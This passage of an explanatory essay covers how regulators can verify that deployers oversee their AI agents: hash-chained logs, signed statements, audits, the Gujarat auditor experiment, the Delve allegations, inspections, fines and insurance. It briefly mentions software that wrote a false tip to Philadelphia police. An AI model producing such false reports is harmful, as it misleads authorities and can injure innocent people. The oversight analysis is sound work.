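A deployer whose agent has harmed someone has a reason to edit the agent's log. Hashes make such edits hard to hide. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different hash, and with a modern function there is no known practical way to find another text with the same hash.

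In a chained log, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose a retailer's hash-chained log has 1,000 entries, and entry 300 shows that a refund agent paid €5,000 to the wrong customer. If the retailer later changes the amount to €50, the hash of entry 300 no longer matches, nor do the 700 that follow. But the retailer could quickly recalculate all 701 hashes, so an outsider who receives the whole log from the retailer learns little from the chain alone about whether the log was altered.

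The chain becomes useful when the retailer regularly sends its latest hash to someone it does not control, such as a timestamping service. The service signs the hash and adds the time. If it received the hash of entry 1,000 at noon, a later change to any of the first 1,000 entries would produce a different hash for entry 1,000, which would not match the service's copy. The retailer can still rewrite new entries before it sends the next hash, so hourly timestamps leave up to an hour for tampering.

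This method protects only what has been recorded. If an engineer switches off logging for ten minutes, or if the log never covered one of the agent's tools, the chain will be intact even though events are missing from it. A false entry, such as one naming a clerk who never saw the refund, also leaves the chain intact.

An outsider can find events missing from the log only by comparing it with a record kept by someone else. If the retailer's bank recorded 10,412 refunds in March and the log contains 10,396, the log lacks at least 16. Emergency dispatchers in San Francisco had their own record of their calls to Waymo during the power cut, so officials did not depend on the company for the number of calls. Comparing records cannot reveal actions that leave no trace outside the company, such as an agent reading a confidential file.

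Complete logs also create a privacy problem. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical agent whose audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest layered logs and role-based access. Hashes would help because a regulator could hold timestamped hashes while the hospital keeps the records. After an incident, the regulator could request particular entries and use the hashes to check that they are unchanged.

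### What a record must contain to prove oversight

Even a complete and unaltered log may not be enough to answer an investigator's question. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) considers yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether protected data left a company or whether a human could have intervened. To settle such a question, Janssen argues, a log must link events to the relevant legal category, for example by labelling a file as protected data. It must also record the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether a message drew on that file or whether a permission was still valid when the agent used it.

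One of his examples involves two agents in the same organisation. One is allowed to read confidential information about a pending deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. An investigator would want to know whether the confidential information had reached the traders, but a simple log would show only a permitted read and a permitted message.

A record that a person approved an action doesn't show whether they could have prevented it. A retailer's log might show that clerk 14 approved a €900 refund at 10:32:07, but if the request reached her screen at 10:32:05, she had two seconds to consider it. An investigator therefore needs to know when the request appeared, when the payment became final, and whether her account let her refuse.

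Janssen concludes that a log could meet the EU AI Act's recording rule and still be useless as evidence that human oversight was possible. He does not claim that the Act requires a particular format. His central argument is close to true by definition, since investigators cannot use a log alone to answer a question that depends on facts it omits. In practice, they can often fill the gaps from staff rotas, permission settings and interviews, so the argument's practical importance depends on how often they cannot.

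He has planned an experiment that would help answer it. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. One panel would use a simple log, another a log that also links related events, and the third a log with both links and legal labels. If the panel with the simple log did as well as the panel with the fullest one, his claim would be wrong or trivial for those cases. The July 2026 version of the paper reports no results.

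*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format for signed statements that deployers could use to document their agents' work. When agents finish a job, such as a change to a program's code, separate software signs a statement that names the models, the accountable owner and any human reviewers, and includes the hash of each session's log. The logs and the signing key are stored where the agents cannot reach them. Another program blocks installation of the new code if the statement is missing.

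That last step partly solves the problem of unrecorded events. The code change exists whether or not anyone logged the work behind it, so a missing statement is easy to notice. But if three sessions contributed to the change and the software captured only two, the signed statement will still look complete. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge this and add that a valid signature does not make the claims in the statement true.

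The format maintained by the software company JFrog is weaker as evidence of supervision. The reviewer field is optional and holds only a login or an email address. In the example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. For customer-service cases, a company may leave out the session log if it contains another firm's trade secrets, which would leave outsiders little to examine. Both authors work for JFrog, and they describe the design without reporting how it performs in use. A deployer that adopted the format could add the time each review took and the reviewer's score on recent tests with planted errors.

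### Signed statements and management certificates

The easiest form of verification is self-attestation, in which the deployer signs a statement that it complies. Knight Capital's chief executive signed one based on an incomplete review. Attestation is more reliable when false statements have consequences. In 2025 the US Justice Department recovered almost $40 million in settlements with eight companies over their claims about cybersecurity, according to the law firm WSGR. But prosecutors can impose such consequences only if they find out that a statement is false.

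A deployer's signed statement of compliance is easier to check when it is specific. If the statement says "At least four trained clerks were on duty in every shift from January to March", an investigator can check it against payroll records. A vague claim such as "We maintain appropriate human oversight" is almost impossible to disprove. Regulators should therefore write the statements that deployers have to sign.

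A company can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An outside body checks that the company has the required management routines and follows them, much as an auditor might check an airline's safety management system without examining an aircraft. A retailer could therefore hold the certificate while its clerks approve most wrong refunds. Janssen also points out that the standard does not define what a record must contain for someone to establish what an agent did.

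A small customer that cannot inspect its suppliers may reasonably prefer one with a certificate from an outside body. The certificate's value depends on how carefully that body checks the supplier, and the supplier normally chooses and pays the body.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its environmental regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, far more than it can inspect closely. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

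Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules for them looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system, and the other had new rules:

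- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

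Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

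The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. This is unusually strong evidence that better checking alone made an existing duty more effective, because the researchers measured pollution itself and the legal limits had not changed. The improved audits cost about $400 more each.

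The experiment cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the new system was subject to all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. The new rules also did nothing about plants that filed no report, which in a typical year were roughly three in ten in both groups.

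Most of this could work for AI deployers. A regulator could collect a fee from each deployer, assign auditors at random, and send a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Tests of a stop function or a backup are simple to repeat, but tests of supervision are harder because a clerk may be tired during the first test and alert during the second. Both teams would need to plant enough errors to account for this variation.

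### The allegations against Delve

Software companies buy audits in a market much like Gujarat's old audit market. Many large American customers will not buy from a software company unless it has a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for these audits.

In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company of faking compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver alleged that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence of board meetings and tests that had never happened, and that it wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review. DeepDelver also alleged that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months had used the same two audit firms, and that these firms approved reports without proper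 checks.

Delve denies the allegations, saying that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers may choose their own auditor, and that standard wording is normal in this kind of work. It later said that an attacker had bought its product under false pretences and taken internal data for a smear campaign. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed the company from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways", but the removal does not establish fraud.

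According to the anonymous account, Delve's work was cheap, like the audits in Gujarat. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000, a price that included a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would have been only $30 an hour. If this account is accurate, the client should have asked how anyone could do the work at that price.

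The conflict of interest exists even if every allegation is false. By Delve's own account, the company under audit picks the auditor, either independently or from Delve's network, so a strict auditor risks losing business to a quicker and cheaper one. A bad audit may also hurt the client later. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones that face liability.

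Accounting firms in the peer review programme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) must have a review by other accountants every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 the institute warned reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see signs of higher risk should compare several files, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026).

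Comparing an auditor's reports across clients is a sensible improvement that takes little effort, because copied text may look normal in one report but not in five. However, the reviewers are still reading the auditor's files, whereas the engineers in Gujarat went back to the plant and measured the pollution again. An auditor who invented different evidence for each client might pass the comparison, but would have trouble if someone visited the client and tried to restore a backup.

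### Inspections and live data

An inspection is most useful when the inspector chooses the time and the sample. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their ordinary audits in advance, so they could run their cleaning equipment on those days. A deployer that expects a visit could likewise bring in extra supervisors just for the visit. German officials can check vehicle keepers at any time, which avoids this problem if they don't announce the checks.

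A regulator can visit a random sample of deployers instead of all of them. If there were 30,000 deployers and it visited 2% each year, it would make 600 visits, which 25 inspectors could manage by making two visits each per month. But a deployer would then be visited only once every 50 years on average, so the regulator would also need large penalties or other ways of finding violations.

Live data feeds can cover the time between visits. A robotaxi company could continuously send the regulator the number of remote assistants logged in, the number of cars waiting for help and the longest wait. With such a feed, officials would have seen within minutes that the queue was growing during the San Francisco power cut. The regulator would also need software that alerts someone when a figure passes a threshold, because its staff could ignore a screen, just as Knight Capital's staff ignored their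 emails.

The deployer's own systems produce these figures, so someone also has to check them. An inspector could visit the control room, count the people at their desks and compare that count with the figure in the feed. Even an accurate feed cannot show whether those people are paying attention. A feed that contains passengers' journeys also creates a privacy risk, so the regulator should ask for totals rather than individual records wherever totals are enough.

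### What chance of detection deters a deployer

Suppose a company saves €2 million a year by employing too few supervisors, and the fine for doing so is €15 million, the fixed amount in the EU AI Act's ceiling for breaches of Article 26. If the company cares only about money, it will comply when the expected fine is larger than the saving:

*p* × €15 million > €2 million

The yearly chance of detection, *p*, must therefore exceed 2/15, or about 13%. This assumes every detection leads to a full fine. If the regulator visits 10% of deployers a year and notices understaffing on half of those visits, the chance is 5% and the expected fine is €750,000, so the company still gains €1.25 million on average by breaking the rule.

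The regulator could correct this by visiting about 27% of deployers a year, or lawmakers could raise the fine to more than €40 million. If planted errors and payroll records revealed the understaffing on every visit, the regulator would need to visit only a little over 13%. A smaller company that can be fined at most €3 million would still profit from understaffing unless the chance of detection exceeded 67%. If the maximum fine were below €2 million, understaffing would be more profitable than complying even if detection were certain.

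Real companies also fear losing customers or, like Cruise, their permits. Some companies break rules through neglect, without ever weighing the penalty, as Knight Capital seems to have done. A higher fine may not make them notice the problem, and advice or a compulsory test might help them more.

The calculation is still useful for deciding where to check. With the same fine, a duty that costs €20,000 a year, such as sending hashes to a timestamping service, needs a detection chance of only about 0.13%. Supervision is among the most expensive duties, so deployers have the most to gain by neglecting it. It is also the hardest duty for outsiders to observe, so regulators should spend most of their inspection time on it.

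### Strict liability and insurers' conditions

Some of this checking might be unnecessary under strict liability, since a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to take worthwhile precautions. If the missing supervisors would cost €2 million a year and prevent €3 million of harm, the company would hire them without an inspector. It could also choose a cheaper precaution that no regulator had thought of, and victims would have a reason to expose violations.

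Insurance can strengthen this effect. Unlike an auditor, an insurer that covers an agent's mistakes loses money if it is too easily satisfied, so it may insist on tested backups or send someone to watch a stop drill. It can also reward good practice with lower premiums. If a company pays €200,000 a year and gets 20% off for proving each month that it can restore its data, it will do the test as long as the proof costs less than €40,000 a year.

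Liability works poorly when victims cannot trace the harm. The Philadelphia police did not know that software had written the false tip until Anthropic told them. A job applicant may never learn that an agent ranked her unfairly, and a customer who loses €30 will rarely sue. If only one in five victims in the example could prove a claim, the company would expect to pay €600,000 for €3 million of harm, and employing too few supervisors would be profitable again.

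Liability also works poorly when the harm could exceed the company's assets. Take a company worth €5 million that has a 1% chance each year of causing €100 million of damage. A precaution that costs €200,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent €500,000 of harm a year on average. But the company can lose at most €5 million, so the precaution saves its owners only €25,000 a year on average, and they have no financial reason to buy it.

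Compulsory insurance for the full €100 million would change the company's decision. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would fall from €1 million to €500,000 if the company took the precaution. The insurer would offer that discount only if it could verify that the precaution was in place, so it would need many of the same tests as a regulator. It may also struggle to price cover for agents, because they have a short accident record. If the policy lets the insurer refuse to pay when the company breaks a condition, the victim bears the loss unless the law makes the insurer pay first and recover the money from the company afterwards.

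Strict liability suits driverless vehicles better than most software agents because a collision can be traced to a time, a place and a number plate, and German law already requires the vehicle's keeper to have insurance. Regulators have more reason to require logs and test them when an agent ranks job applicants, because without a record the applicants may be unable to show what the agent did.
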